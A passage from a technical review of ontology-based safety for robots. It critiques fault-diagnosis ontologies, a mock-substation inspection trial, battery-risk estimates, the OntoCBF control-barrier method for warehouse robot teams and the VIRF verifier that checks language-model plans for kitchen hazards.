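The paper's main example is a right-hand motor that has overheated. The model contains two possible causes, a hot motor driver and a stuck wheel. Live readings show that both the motor and its driver are hot, so the rules put both in the "high temperature" state. No rule can put the wheel in any state, and the reasoner derives no connection between the wheel and the motor. Zaki and colleagues write that this "would confirm" the driver as the cause.

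The wheel has no sensor, so the reasoner would derive nothing about it whether it was turning freely or jammed against a pipe. The lack of a result therefore can't show which is the case. The diagnosis treats a missing statement as false, just as the program did when it took an unplugged crack detector as a sign that the housing was sound.

The model's relations also allow the opposite explanation. The causal relation between motor and driver is symmetric, so either can heat the other, and Zaki and colleagues acknowledge that the motor may have heated the driver. If it did, something else heated the motor, and in the model a stuck wheel can do that. The motor would then heat the driver, giving exactly the readings in the example. A stuck wheel could also heat the driver more directly, because a motor that cannot turn draws a large current through the driver.

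In a separate test, the ontology did identify a "possible wheel stuck" when the motor was hot and every component above it in the tree was healthy. A jammed wheel that also heats the driver does not meet that condition, so the robot would wrongly diagnose a driver fault. The mistake matters because the two faults need different responses. A robot with a badly cooled driver might let it cool and then drive home slowly at low power, while one with a jammed wheel could burn out its motor trying to do the same.

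The graded verbs do not show which cause is likelier. Suppose that in 1,000 missions a faulty driver makes both components hot five times and a jammed wheel does so three times. When both are hot, the driver is at fault in five cases out of eight, and a robot that always blames it is wrong in the other three. "Might cause" and "must cause" do not express these frequencies. "Must cause" describes how reliably a jammed wheel heats the motor, but a diagnosis needs the probability that the wheel is jammed given that the motor is hot, which also depends on how often wheels jam. The paper also gives no rule for combining verbs, so it is unclear what follows when one thing "should" cause a second that "might" cause a third. The verbs can still help a technician decide what to look at first.

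The paper's worked example uses only the temperatures, but the robot also measured the current in the motor driver. Using both would have given better evidence, because a hot driver at normal current suggests a fault in the driver or its cooling, whereas a high current suggests that the motor is under heavy load, perhaps from a jammed wheel or a steep ramp.

### Test results and reasoning time

Zaki and colleagues tested the ontology on a Husky, a wheeled robot made by Clearpath, in a confined space built to resemble an offshore energy installation. Missions lasted between 5 and 30 minutes. The researchers introduced faults at random intervals, and the robot also developed some of its own, which the system handled too. There were five test cases:

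- a prediction of low battery voltage
- a prediction of high temperature in the motor driver
- simultaneous faults in the motor and the driver
- a search for the root cause when two components affect a third
- a possible fault in the wheel, which has no sensor

The system passed all five tests. The result is hard to judge because the paper does not report the number of missions, false alarms or missed faults, and five passes are far too few to estimate a failure rate. In every case the output was a tree of connected components, which is a useful list of possible sources of the fault but can be correct without identifying the actual one. The hardware expert who checked the results had also helped to supply the knowledge in the ontology, so any misconception the expert had about the robot could have entered the model and gone unnoticed in the check.

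Reasoning over an ontology of 2,200 KB took 10 milliseconds. The researchers measured this after the mission, on a separate PC with recorded data, so the figure excludes the load from the robot's other software. During a mission, new data entered the ontology about once a second. A fault could therefore go unnoticed for about a second before reasoning began, and 10 milliseconds of reasoning would add little to that delay.

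The ontology's size is more of a problem. It took up only 2 KB when empty but grew to about 25 times the size of the raw data, so 112 KB of readings needed 2,800 KB. At that ratio, if one second's readings take up 200 bytes and the robot keeps them all, the ontology reaches the 2,200 KB used in the timing test in a little over seven minutes, and 9 MB by the end of a 30-minute mission. The developer would have to discard old readings, but a slow rise in temperature shows up only in a long series.

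Reasoning was far slower in later measurements. Zaki (2024), in *Coupling Machine Learning with Ontology for Robotics Applications*, applied the same type of model to a Jackal, a smaller Clearpath robot. Reasoning took about 2 seconds for an ontology of 0.343 MB and 30 seconds for one of 4 MB. Linear interpolation gives about 16 seconds for 2.2 MB, roughly 1,600 times the 10 milliseconds reported in 2021. The robots and ontologies differed, and the computers may have too, but the later paper does not discuss the gap. At 2 seconds per check, a robot that receives new data every second falls further behind with each reading. The 2021 figure is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is fast enough.

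### Three missions in a mock substation

Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues (2021), in *Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics*, made the ontology part of a complete inspection system. Their Husky carried two arms and a radar for detecting corrosion, and it worked at an onshore training site laid out like an offshore substation. An operator drove it around to map the site, then marked the places to inspect. On the mission, the robot left its base, scanned one place with the radar, went through the narrowest passage to scan a second, and drove back. A digital twin, a computer model updated with live data, showed a remote operator the robot's condition.

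The researchers planned three scenarios. On the return journey they triggered three problems: a hot motor, a program using too much memory or processing power, and a low battery.

| Scenario | Condition of the robot | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy run | No warnings or faults | The robot reports that it is healthy | Mission completed |
| Warnings only | Values past a warning threshold but short of the fault threshold | The robot informs the operator and continues | Mission completed |
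| Major fault | Several warnings and a battery past the fault threshold | The robot stops where it is and waits for recovery | Mission terminated automatically |

The low battery ended the third mission. A watchdog, a small program that monitored fault messages from the ontology, stopped the robot, and the digital twin displayed the fault in red. The faults were simulated in software, so no motor actually overheated. The trial is therefore good evidence that a fault message stops the robot and reaches the operator, but not that the robot can detect real damage.

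In the published pseudocode, each check compares one number with a threshold, which a few lines of ordinary code could do without an ontology. The ontology is useful for tracing connections between components, but the decision to stop did not require it. Mitchell and colleagues call this process self-certification, although it mainly covers the robot's own health.

The pseudocode also has a weakness in how it handles warnings. When a value passes the warning threshold, the program prompts the operator to decide whether to stop. The mission stops only if the answer is "yes", so, taken literally, it continues if the operator doesn't answer. These robots are meant to work out of sight of their operators, in steel rooms where radio links are unreliable, so a warning will probably go unanswered at some point. A safer program would set a time limit for the reply and stop the mission if none arrived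 in time.

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the robot is. The paper describes a strategy of sending a failing robot to an accessible recovery zone, but in the third scenario the robot stayed where the fault occurred. That is usually fine on an open floor, but in the narrow passage a Husky with a flat battery could block the way out for anyone working behind it. To reach the recovery zone, the robot has to turn back while it still has enough charge, and a fixed threshold is a poor way to decide when to do so.

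### Estimating remaining charge and battery life

Suppose a land robot uses ROSA's limit of 25% charge. Its battery stores 500 watt-hours when new, and the drive back to base uses 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 because of detours and rough floors. At 25% charge, the new battery holds 125 watt-hours, 35 more than the average drive needs. If consumption is normally distributed, the robot runs out on about 1 in 100 such drives.

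Two years later, the battery holds only 400 watt-hours when full. The display still reads 25%, but that now means 100 watt-hours, and the risk of running out has risen to about 25%. The capacity estimate is also uncertain, and a standard deviation of 40 watt-hours raises the risk to about 29%. To bring the risk back to 1%, the robot would have to turn round at about 34% charge.

The missing number in this example is the battery's state of health, its present capacity as a share of its original capacity. Zaki uses it to illustrate knowledge that engineers can't look up when they build an ontology. He proposes that a machine-learning program estimate it from sensor data before and during the mission and enter the result in the fact base. He cites earlier work that estimated battery health with four different algorithms, but neither of his own experiments estimates it. Zhao, Osborne and colleagues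 had linked battery forecasts to mathematical proof in *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics and Health Management* (2019). A model checker that handles probabilities can use a battery estimate to calculate how likely a robot is to return to base from a planned mission.

Estimates of this kind could also help with the wheel that has no sensor. In his second experiment, Zaki sent the Jackal around a square with 1.6-metre sides and caused five faults: interrupted lidar data, interrupted motion sensor data, drift in the measured distance, a deflating tyre, and a heavy bag in the robot's path that the lidar could not detect. He then trained a neural network on three sets of data containing the drive commands, the status of the navigation software and the robot's estimated motion. These data show when the robot has been commanded to move but isn't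 moving, which may well mean that it is stuck.

The paper doesn't report the network's accuracy on these faults. Its training and test data came from the same runs, so even a high score would have been weak evidence of how it would perform on a new day or a different floor. Training took about two hours, too long to repeat during a mission. An expert then helped to turn the results into SWRL rules. This step can discard the probabilities that made the network useful, such as a 60% chance that the wheel is stuck, because a SWRL rule either applies or doesn't.

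Keeping the probability would be better. A separate program can calculate the probability that the robot will run out of charge on the way home and enter it in the fact base as an ordinary number. A rule then compares that number with a limit. The calculation can change as the battery ages without anyone rewriting the rule. The limit, whether 1% or something stricter, belongs in the safety model.

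## From safety rules to limits on movement

A robot usually has minutes to respond to a low battery, but it may have less than a second to respond to a person who steps into its path. If a monitor reports only that the required distance has been breached, the warning comes too late, because the robot still has to brake. A rule about distance therefore has to limit the robot's speed while there is still room to stop. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called OntoCBF. An ontology determines which distances each robot has to keep, and a controller turns them into limits on acceleration. The method has so far run only in simulation.

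### One rule, from statement to motor command

Suppose a warehouse robot picks up a drum of chemicals. It must then keep the drum at least 2 metres from people. The ontology contains no distance rule about chemicals, but the limit follows from four more general statements.

| Statement | In the ontology |
|---|---|
| Every chemical is a hazardous payload. | Chemical ⊑ HazardousPayload |
| A hazard carrier is a robot that carries a hazardous payload. | HazardCarrier ≡ ControlledAgent ⊓ ∃carries.HazardousPayload |
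| If a robot carries a load and the load is near a person, the relation "nearCarried" holds between robot and person. | carries ∘ near ⊑ nearCarried |
| The load of a hazard carrier stays at least 2 m from people near it. | nearCarried(HazardCarrier, Human): 2.0 m |

The sign ∘ joins two relations end to end. The last line is a safety axiom, which attaches a distance to a relation and two classes. The rule takes effect in six steps:

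1. The task software records the pickup by adding "the robot carries the drum" to the fact base.
2. The reasoner derives that the drum is a hazardous payload and that the robot is a hazard carrier.
3. A worker comes within 7 metres of the drum, and the sensing software adds "the drum is near the worker". The reasoner derives that the 2-metre rule applies to this robot and this worker.
4. The controller turns the rule into a limit on the robot's acceleration, which depends on the current distance and speeds.
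5. Twenty times a second, a filter checks the acceleration that the task software requests. If it breaks a limit, the filter replaces it with the closest acceleration that breaks none, and the robot carries that out.
6. When the robot puts the drum down, the task software deletes the fact about carrying it, and the limit disappears.

The reasoner runs only when a fact of this kind changes, which happened about 270 times in a 40-second run with eight robots. Wu and colleagues compiled the class axioms into simple if-then rules that process a fact base in 0.06 milliseconds, compared with 332 milliseconds for HermiT, a general OWL reasoner. The two agreed on all 72 random fact bases, and a proof shows that the compiled rules miss no conclusion about the robots, loads and people in the fact base. Storing only current classes and relations helps keep the fact base small. The fault-diagnosis ontology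 of Zaki and colleagues also stored sensor readings, and grew to megabytes.

A robot can break a safety rule the moment it picks something up. If a worker is standing 1 metre from the drum when the robot lifts it, the 2-metre rule starts to apply when the worker is already too close. Before each pickup, the reasoner therefore works out which limits would apply and delays the pickup until the robot could meet all of them with a margin of 0.2 m/s. Without this check, 217 pickups in one set of 100 simulated runs began too close to a person.

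The simulated warehouse has five other distance rules. Robots must stay at least 0.3 metres from each other and 0.5 metres from people, flying robots 1 metre from people, and loads of any kind 0.8 metres from people. Ground robots must also stay at least 1 metre from the centre of a restricted zone, but flying robots may cross the zone. Engineers wrote these rules by hand, although language models can propose similar ones. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) gives the example of keeping a container of liquid away from electronics.

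### A speed limit that falls with distance

A control barrier function (CBF) gives every situation a number, which is positive while the robot is within a limit, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The controller may choose any action that keeps the number from falling faster than a permitted rate, which shrinks to zero as the number approaches zero. A robot that starts within the limit then stays within it, as long as a permitted action always exists. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, lists uses in cars, quadrotors and walking robots.

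OntoCBF uses a function that Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, derived from the stopping distance. A robot that approaches at speed c and brakes at rate A travels c²/(2A) before it stops. If it is at distance d and has to stay at distance D, it has d − D available. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted closing speed, √(2A(d − D)). The function is the permitted closing speed minus the actual one:

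h = √(2A(d − D)) + n·Δv

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | The margin, in m/s, between the permitted and the actual closing speed |
| d | The distance between the robot, or its load, and the person |
| D | The distance that the rule requires |
| A | The braking capability, the rate in m/s² at which the closing speed can fall |
| n | An arrow of length 1 that points from the person to the robot or load |
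| Δv | The robot's velocity minus the person's velocity |
| n·Δv | The rate at which the distance grows, which is negative when the two approach each other |

In an invented example, a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a person who is standing still 3 metres away. Its controller uses a braking deceleration, A, of 1 m/s², so the permitted closing speed is √(2 × 1 × (3 − 1)) = 2 m/s. From that speed the robot needs 2 metres to stop, which brings it to rest exactly at the limit. If its brakes are worn and the true value of A is 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 metres. The robot then crosses the 1-metre limit at about 1.4 m/s and hits the person at 1 m/s, even though the controller calculated the permitted speed correctly from the value of A it had.

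To turn h into a limit on acceleration, OntoCBF requires that

ḣ ≥ −γh³

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a constant that sets how late the robot may brake. Wu and colleagues used γ = 1, the most cautious value they tried. They also assumed that a person may speed up towards the robot by as much as 0.5 m/s², and subtracted this from the robot's own braking. A ground carrier that brakes at 1 m/s² therefore has A = 0.5 when it approaches a person.

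If the carrier's chemical drum is 3 metres from a worker, the permitted closing speed is √(2 × 0.5 × (3 − 2)) = 1 m/s. If the worker walks towards the robot at 0.8 m/s, the robot may approach at only 0.2 m/s. With an ordinary parcel, which has to stay only 0.8 metres away, it could approach at about 0.7 m/s.

Even a stationary robot may have to react. For a head-on approach at closing speed c, the condition on ḣ becomes

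acceleration away from the person ≥ A·c/√(2A(d − D)) − γh³ + 0.5

With the carrier at rest and the worker walking towards it, c is 0.8 and h is 0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.4 − 0.008 + 0.5, or about 0.9 m/s². The robot has to back away at nearly its full acceleration of 1 m/s², whatever may be behind it. (These figures leave out a 5-centimetre margin that the filter adds to every distance.)

Industrial robots already follow a rule of this type, called speed and separation monitoring. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes how its formulas moved from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. According to *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), the required distance includes the person's movement, the robot's movement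 before it reacts, its stopping distance and margins for measurement errors. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) converts this distance into a maximum approach speed, much as the barrier function does. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), Parma, Tonola and colleagues built the rule into a barrier function and tested it on a real robot arm.

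Unlike the industrial rule, OntoCBF's formula has no term for reaction time. In the invented example, a delay of 0.2 seconds at 2 m/s would use up 40 centimetres of the 2 metres available. OntoCBF holds each command for 0.05 seconds, and its guarantees do not cover what happens between commands.

The simulated people also walk slowly, at no more than 0.8 m/s. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites an approach speed of 1.6 m/s for a walking person, from ISO 13855. If a person approaches at 0.8 m/s, a carrier with a hazardous load has to detect them 4.6 metres away to stop in time. At 1.6 m/s, it would have to detect them 7.8 metres away, which is farther than the 7 metres at which OntoCBF starts to apply its rules.

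### Inheriting rules and inheriting brakes

When a warehouse buys a new model of drone, someone has to decide which rules apply to it and whether the existing safety proof still holds. Software can work out the rules automatically from an ontology. If every drone is a flying robot and every flying robot must stay at least 1 metre from people, the new model must too. Whether the proof still holds depends partly on how quickly the drone can stop, and a class name contains no information about that.

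Wu and colleagues separate the two questions in a theorem about what they call certificates. A certificate in this sense is a mathematical result and has no legal force. It consists of a set of barrier functions and a set of situations in which the team always has some action that satisfies all of them at once. The theorem concerns replacing a robot of an old class with one of a new subclass:

- **Rules.** The new robot has the same limits as the old one if it belongs to the same classes among those that affect the safety rules, carries its load in the same position and has the same braking value in the formulas.
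- **Braking.** The certificate carries over if, in addition, the new robot can produce every motion that the old one could produce in the same situation. Any action that kept the old team safe is then still available.
- **Weaker robots.** For simple simulated robots, which can accelerate up to a fixed limit along each axis, the condition on braking is also necessary. If the new robot is weaker, some situations that the old formula counts as safe lead to a breach whatever the robot does.

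The warehouse has three types of drone, all with the same distance rules.

| Robot | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Braking value in the formulas (m/s²) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2.0 | 2.0 | Established for the original team |
| LightDrone | 3.0 | 2.0, inherited from Drone | Carries over |
| HeavyDrone | 1.0 | 1.0, its own | Needs a new one |

LightDrone can do everything Drone can, so it may use Drone's braking value, although it could brake harder. HeavyDrone is also a drone, but Drone's value would be dangerous for it. At its normal speed of 1.5 m/s, with a person walking towards it at 0.8 m/s, HeavyDrone has to start slowing down when the person is 6.3 metres away. With Drone's value, the formula would allow it to keep its normal speed until the person was 2.8 metres away.

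To test this, Wu and colleagues flew a simulated HeavyDrone towards a person who walked straight at it, in 91 encounters that all began at a safe distance and speed. With its own braking value, the drone never came closer than 1.12 metres, whatever the value of γ. With Drone's value and γ = 1, it stayed at least 1 metre away every time, and the formula required harder braking than it could manage in only 1% of encounters. At γ = 30, this happened in every encounter, and the drone came too close in 48% of them, once to within 0.75 metres. Tests at the cautious setting of γ = 1 alone would have suggested that the wrong braking value was fine, and an operator who later raised γ to speed up deliveries would have exposed people to the error.

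The theorem compares classes, but braking can vary between machines of the same class. If wear lengthens a robot's stopping distance from 50 to 70 centimetres at the same speed, the robot has lost 29% of its braking, yet its class has not changed. It now relates to its own class as HeavyDrone does to Drone. A heavy load can have the same effect, so engineers have to measure the braking value with the loads the robot will carry. The formula should therefore use the braking value from the robot's self model, with current measurements for that machine.

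Real wheels also make the condition on motion hard to meet. The simulated robots can accelerate in any direction, while many wheeled robots have to turn first. Wu and colleagues extended the theorem to such a robot by controlling a point 10 centimetres in front of it. A robot of this kind that drives at up to 1 m/s and turns at up to 2 radians a second would need an angular acceleration of at least 34 radians per second squared to match a simulated robot that accelerates at 1 m/s². At that acceleration, it would go from not turning to its full turning rate in about 0.06 seconds.

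### The warehouse study

In the main experiment, two drones, four ground carriers and two patrolling rovers shared a 12-by-12-metre floor with four people, who ignored the robots. Each run lasted 40 seconds and counted as a violation if any pair came closer than its rule allowed. Wu and colleagues ran five scenarios 100 times each and compared OntoCBF with two tables of distances and braking values. The hand-written table covered the original team's robots and loads and used ordinary default values for everything else. The cautious table treated anything unlisted like the weakest and most restricted entry.

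| Scenario | Hand-written table: runs with a violation (%) | Cautious table (%) | OntoCBF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| New robots: a LightDrone, a HeavyDrone and a forklift | 89 | 17 | 20 |
| New load: chemicals | 99 | 20 | 22 |
| New combinations: drones with hazardous loads | 100 | 28 | 40 |
| Four times the floor area, with 32 robots | 67 | 67 | 70 |

Without any filter, every run had a violation. The hand-written table did as well as OntoCBF with the original team, but failed in 89–100% of runs with new classes or combinations. The unlisted drones kept 0.5 metres from people instead of the required 1, and chemicals stayed 0.8 metres away instead of the required 2.

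The comparison somewhat favors the ontology, because someone had to record in it that a LightDrone is a drone and how hard it brakes, while nobody updated the table. Covering the three scenarios with new classes or combinations took 10 statements in the ontology and would have taken 18 entries in the table. The 89–100% therefore measures what happens when nobody updates a table, which is a realistic mistake in a warehouse that keeps buying equipment, but it is not evidence that a complete table would fail.

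The logic makes a difference here, unlike in the mock substation, where simple thresholds could have made the decision to stop. When the researchers removed the statement that links a robot to the people near its load, every run in all five scenarios had a violation. When they removed the classification of loads, 99 of the 100 runs with chemicals had one.

The cautious table had fewer violations than OntoCBF in every scenario, although most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. It achieved this partly by doing less work, keeping the new drones out of the restricted zone, which drones may cross, and making only 65% as many deliveries as OntoCBF with new robots and 91% as many with new combinations. Its braking value was safe only because no new robot braked less strongly than the weakest known one. A new model that braked at 0.8 m/s² would have received a value of 1. Still,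 a cautious table is a serious alternative to an ontology for an operator who can accept the lost deliveries.

OntoCBF itself had violations in 20–70% of runs, far too many for a real warehouse. Most were shallow, and the median of the deepest intrusions was 10–17% of the required distance, or 20 to 34 centimetres under the 2-metre rule. In 56–68% of cases, the robot was not moving towards the other party when the violation began, so a person had often walked up to it. The 70% in the largest scenario is less alarming because that floor held four times as many robots and people. If four separate floors each had a 22% chance of a violation, at least one would have a violation in 63% of runs.

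Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to teach the robots to choose actions that the filter would rarely have to correct. When the robots used this policy with the filter, the share of runs with a violation fell to 11–65%, although they had trained only with the original team. Without the filter, robots using the same policy broke a rule in every run.

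All of these results assume correct labels for people, robots and loads, an assumption that the researchers tested separately with a faulty transponder.

### Rules that conflict only in motion

OntoCBF had applied the right rules and braking values, so something else must have caused its violations. Wu and colleagues traced 466 of them, and each began within a second of a conflict, a moment when a robot could meet any one of its limits but no single acceleration would meet them all. By comparison, only 2–3% of all the robots' time steps had a conflict in the preceding second. The paper also proves that, with correct braking values and continuous control, a robot that starts safely can break a limit only after a conflict.

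Three robots are enough to make a breach of the minimum distance unavoidable. In another invented example, three robots are in a line, each can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², and they have to stay 1 metre apart. The middle robot is at rest, and the outer two, each 1.08 metres from it, approach it from opposite sides at 0.5 m/s.

The rule for each pair adds the braking of both robots, because the middle robot can help by moving away. With A = 2, the permitted closing speed is √(2 × 2 × 0.08), or 0.57 m/s, so both approaching robots are within their limits. The two outer robots are also far enough from each other. But each outer robot needs 12.5 centimetres to stop and has only 8, so the middle robot would have to move away in both directions at once, which it cannot do.

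Once both outer robots have stopped, they are at most 1.91 metres apart, so the robot between them is less than 1 metre from at least one of them. Swerving does not help, because each robot can move at most 12.5 centimetres sideways in the half second available. Even if two of them swerve in opposite directions, the closest pair ends up at most 0.99 metres apart. If the required distance includes no margin, that pair collides.

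Wu and colleagues prove that no fixed reduction in the braking the formula assumes is enough to keep teams of every size safe. If the formula uses a fraction θ of the robots' true braking, a line of more than 1 + 1/θ robots can still reach a situation in which every pair is within its limit but a breach is unavoidable. This can happen with four robots if the formula assumes half the true braking, and with six if it assumes a quarter.

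An assessor who certified the rules one at a time could therefore approve an unsafe system, because the robot can brake hard enough to obey each rule on its own. An OWL reasoner would find no contradiction either, because "stay 2 metres from people" and "stay 0.3 metres from other robots" are logically consistent. They conflict only at certain positions and speeds, which the class axioms don't describe. In terms of the five premises, the robot may still lack a safe response even if the safety model contains every limit and the reasoning is correct.

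Conflicts also restrict what a new robot can inherit. Wu and colleagues checked 78,837 situations with the original robot team. In 94.4% of them, some joint action satisfied all the limits. In the other 5.6%, no joint action did, even though every pair was within its limit. The original team's certificate cannot include those situations, so a LightDrone can't inherit a certificate that includes them.

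The filter must still send the motors a command during a conflict, so OntoCBF chooses a compromise that keeps the shortfalls small and weights every rule equally. A shortfall in braking for a person counts the same as an equal shortfall for another robot. Wu and colleagues list priorities that favour people as future work. A heavier penalty for breaking limits would help only up to a point. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) shows that, with its own controller, part of the shortfall remains however high the penalty, because robots cannot brake infinitely hard.

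### Checking the rules together

Wang and colleagues noted in 2016 that limits on movement may conflict in crowded situations. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that limits may also conflict with what the motors can do. Some conflicts arise only because of how the robots divide the work of avoiding each other. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more of that work to robots that can brake or turn more effectively in the direction needed to avoid a collision.

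*Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) presents a test of whether all the limits can be met together at a given moment. The test compares what the limits require with what the motors can supply, and if the limits require too much, it identifies the pair of robots responsible. In 52 simulated conflicts, dropping the limit for that pair resolved the conflict 94% of the time, while dropping the limit for the two robots closest together rarely did. The same calculation can divide the work of avoidance so that the most constrained robot has as much room as possible. In simulations with robots of differing strength, this cut the number of runs with a violation from 118 to 24 out of 160.

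However, the test covers only the present moment. In the example with three robots, it would correctly report a conflict, but nothing can prevent the breach from those positions and speeds. An assessor would want to know that the robots never get into such a situation.

*A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method from Kim's group, which addresses this by looking ahead. The filter allows a robot to take an action only if all the robots nearby could still brake to a standstill afterwards without coming too close to one another. It simulates this emergency stop for every pair, using each robot's own braking and steering. If the requested actions fail the check, the filter blends them with braking until they pass. The three robots in the example would have had to slow down earlier, because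 the emergency stop no longer works from their positions.

In 150 simulated trials with 10, 20 or 30 robots, no pair broke its distance limit. Without the filter, 86% of the trials with 30 robots had a violation. The price was that 85.6% of robots reached their goals in time, compared with 90.2% without it. Two variations of the experiment support the case for joint checks with accurate data:

- When the filter used one braking model for all robots, 28% of the trials with 30 robots had a violation, the same kind of error as giving a HeavyDrone the brakes of a Drone.
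- When each robot decided for itself how much to brake, 26 of 50 trials contained actions that the robots had approved separately but that failed the check in combination.

Kim and colleagues also ran the filter on five real robots at up to 0.3 m/s, and they kept their distances.

The proof behind this method assumes that every pair can still stop safely when it first comes within range, and that everyone brakes as predicted. Robots under common control can satisfy these assumptions, but the people in the warehouse study kept walking. If a worker walks up to a stationary carrier, the drum is then less than 2 metres from a person even though the robot has not moved, and backing away may bring it too close to someone else. A rule that the robot must stand still whenever a person is within 2 metres would be much easier to guarantee, but it would not keep the worker away from a leaking drum.

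## Checking the plans of robots that use language models

A filter on movement can keep a robot away from people, but it won't stop the robot from heating soup in a metal pot in a microwave. Each movement in that task is harmless, but putting metal in a microwave and switching it on is dangerous, so something has to check the plan. When a robot chooses among actions that a developer listed in advance, as with ROSA, engineers can do much of that checking before deployment. Newer robots may get their plans from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that plans tasks lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions. Such a model can turn "heat the soup" into steps for a kitchen that no developer has seen, so nobody can approve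 all its plans beforehand. It can also write dangerous plans as fluently as safe ones.

A semantic model makes it possible to check each plan just before the robot carries it out. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, the Verifiable Iterative Refinement Framework (VIRF). This team is different from the one that built OntoCBF. In VIRF, a language model proposes a plan, a reasoner tries it out on a copy of the fact base, and the language model revises the plan if the reasoner finds a hazard. VIRF has not yet run on a physical robot.

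### A metal pot in the microwave

VIRF defines each hazard as a class, so the reasoner can classify a situation as hazardous in the same way that it classifies a pipe crawler as an inspection robot. The metal pot example needs two axioms, which are slightly simplified here.

| Statement | In the ontology |
|---|---|
| An unsafely used microwave is a microwave that is on and contains something metal. | UnsafeMicrowaveUsage ≡ Microwave ⊓ ∃hasState.On ⊓ ∃contains.(∃hasMaterial.Metal) |
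| Every pot is metal. | Pot ⊑ ∃hasMaterial.Metal |

The user asks for a hot pot, and the language model proposes seven actions: find the microwave, pick up the pot, find the microwave again, open it, put the pot in, close it and turn it on. The check then proceeds as follows:

1. The verifier copies the fact base, so that it can change the copy without affecting the robot's actual beliefs.
2. It checks that the first action is possible. A robot cannot pick up a pot that it has not located, for example.
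3. It applies the action's effects to the copy, and the reasoner derives what follows.
4. If no object now belongs to a hazard class, the verifier moves on to the next action. The first six actions pass, because a pot in a microwave that is off is not a hazard.
5. The seventh action turns the microwave on. The reasoner derives that the pot is metal and that the microwave belongs to the class UnsafeMicrowaveUsage.
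6. The verdict is "unsafe". A report names the seventh action, the rule and the smallest set of facts that triggered it, and suggests a remedy.
7. The language model receives the report in plain English and either writes a new plan or gives up.

If the verdict is "safe", the robot may carry out the plan. If it is "unknown", the robot asks the user, adds the answer to the fact base and checks again. After a fixed number of rounds without a safe plan, it rejects the task.

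In a version of the example with soup in the pot, the second plan pours the soup into a glass bowl and heats that instead. (As printed, the new plan never opens the microwave. The check in step 2 should catch this, so the example is probably abridged.) The report helps because it comes from the reasoner's own derivation. A second language model criticising the plan might have given an explanation that sounded just as good but wasn't the real reason for its verdict.

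The reasoner takes one to two seconds for each action. VIRF first simulates the effects of all the actions, which is quick, and then reasons about the resulting situations in parallel, so checking a whole plan takes about three seconds. This is fast enough because the robot has not yet moved, but it would be far too slow for reacting to a person who steps into the robot's path.

Wu and colleagues chose OWL for its open-world assumption, but their published procedure returns "safe" whenever the reasoner derives no hazard. In effect, it treats an unproven hazard as absent, as Prolog would. Suppose the ontology lacked the axiom about pots and the camera had not identified the material. The reasoner could not establish whether the pot was metal, so no hazard class would apply and the plan would pass.

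VIRF partly remedies this with a rule that classifies running a microwave as hazardous if it contains an object of unknown material. The rule works only if the perception software explicitly records the material as "unknown", and an engineer has to write a similar rule for every other property that matters. A stricter verifier would require proof that everything in the microwave is suitable for it, and return "unknown" if it found none. It would also ask the user many more questions.

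The procedure also checks for any hazard in the kitchen, including those that existed before the robot acted. One axiom counts a child near a sharp object as a hazard. If a parent asks the robot to take a knife away from a child, the robot first has to find the knife. The child is still near it after that action, so the procedure, taken literally, rejects the plan at the first step. The verifier would avoid this if it compared the hazards before and after each action and ignored those that the plan neither creates nor makes worse.

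### Drafting rules from documents

A verifier of this kind needs many rules, and people are slow to write them in formal logic, so Wu and colleagues used a language model to draft them. They collected about 40 documents on kitchen safety from public health agencies, fire departments, insurers and others. An expert enters a question, such as what the rules are for electrical appliances near water, and a search program finds relevant passages. The language model drafts an axiom and cites its source sentences. Software then matches the terms to those already in the ontology, proposes a place for any new class and checks that the axiom doesn't contradict existing ones. The expert compares the axiom with its source and accepts, edits or rejects it. If sources conflict, official standards take precedence over manufacturers' warnings, and the expert chooses the most cautious rule.

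Three experts worked through 124 drafts in two days and kept 92.

| Decision | Drafts | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 63 | 50.8 |
| Accepted after a minor edit, such as a corrected term | 21 | 16.9 |
| Accepted after a change of meaning | 8 | 6.5 |
| Rejected | 32 | 25.8 |

The experts narrowed a rule about "liquids" to flammable liquids, for instance, and rejected hazards that the source did not mention. The human check was clearly necessary, since the experts rejected a quarter of the drafts and changed the meaning of others. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that language models may help to produce safety specifications in general but should not be trusted to validate them. It also recommends comparing each specification with how the system behaves in practice.

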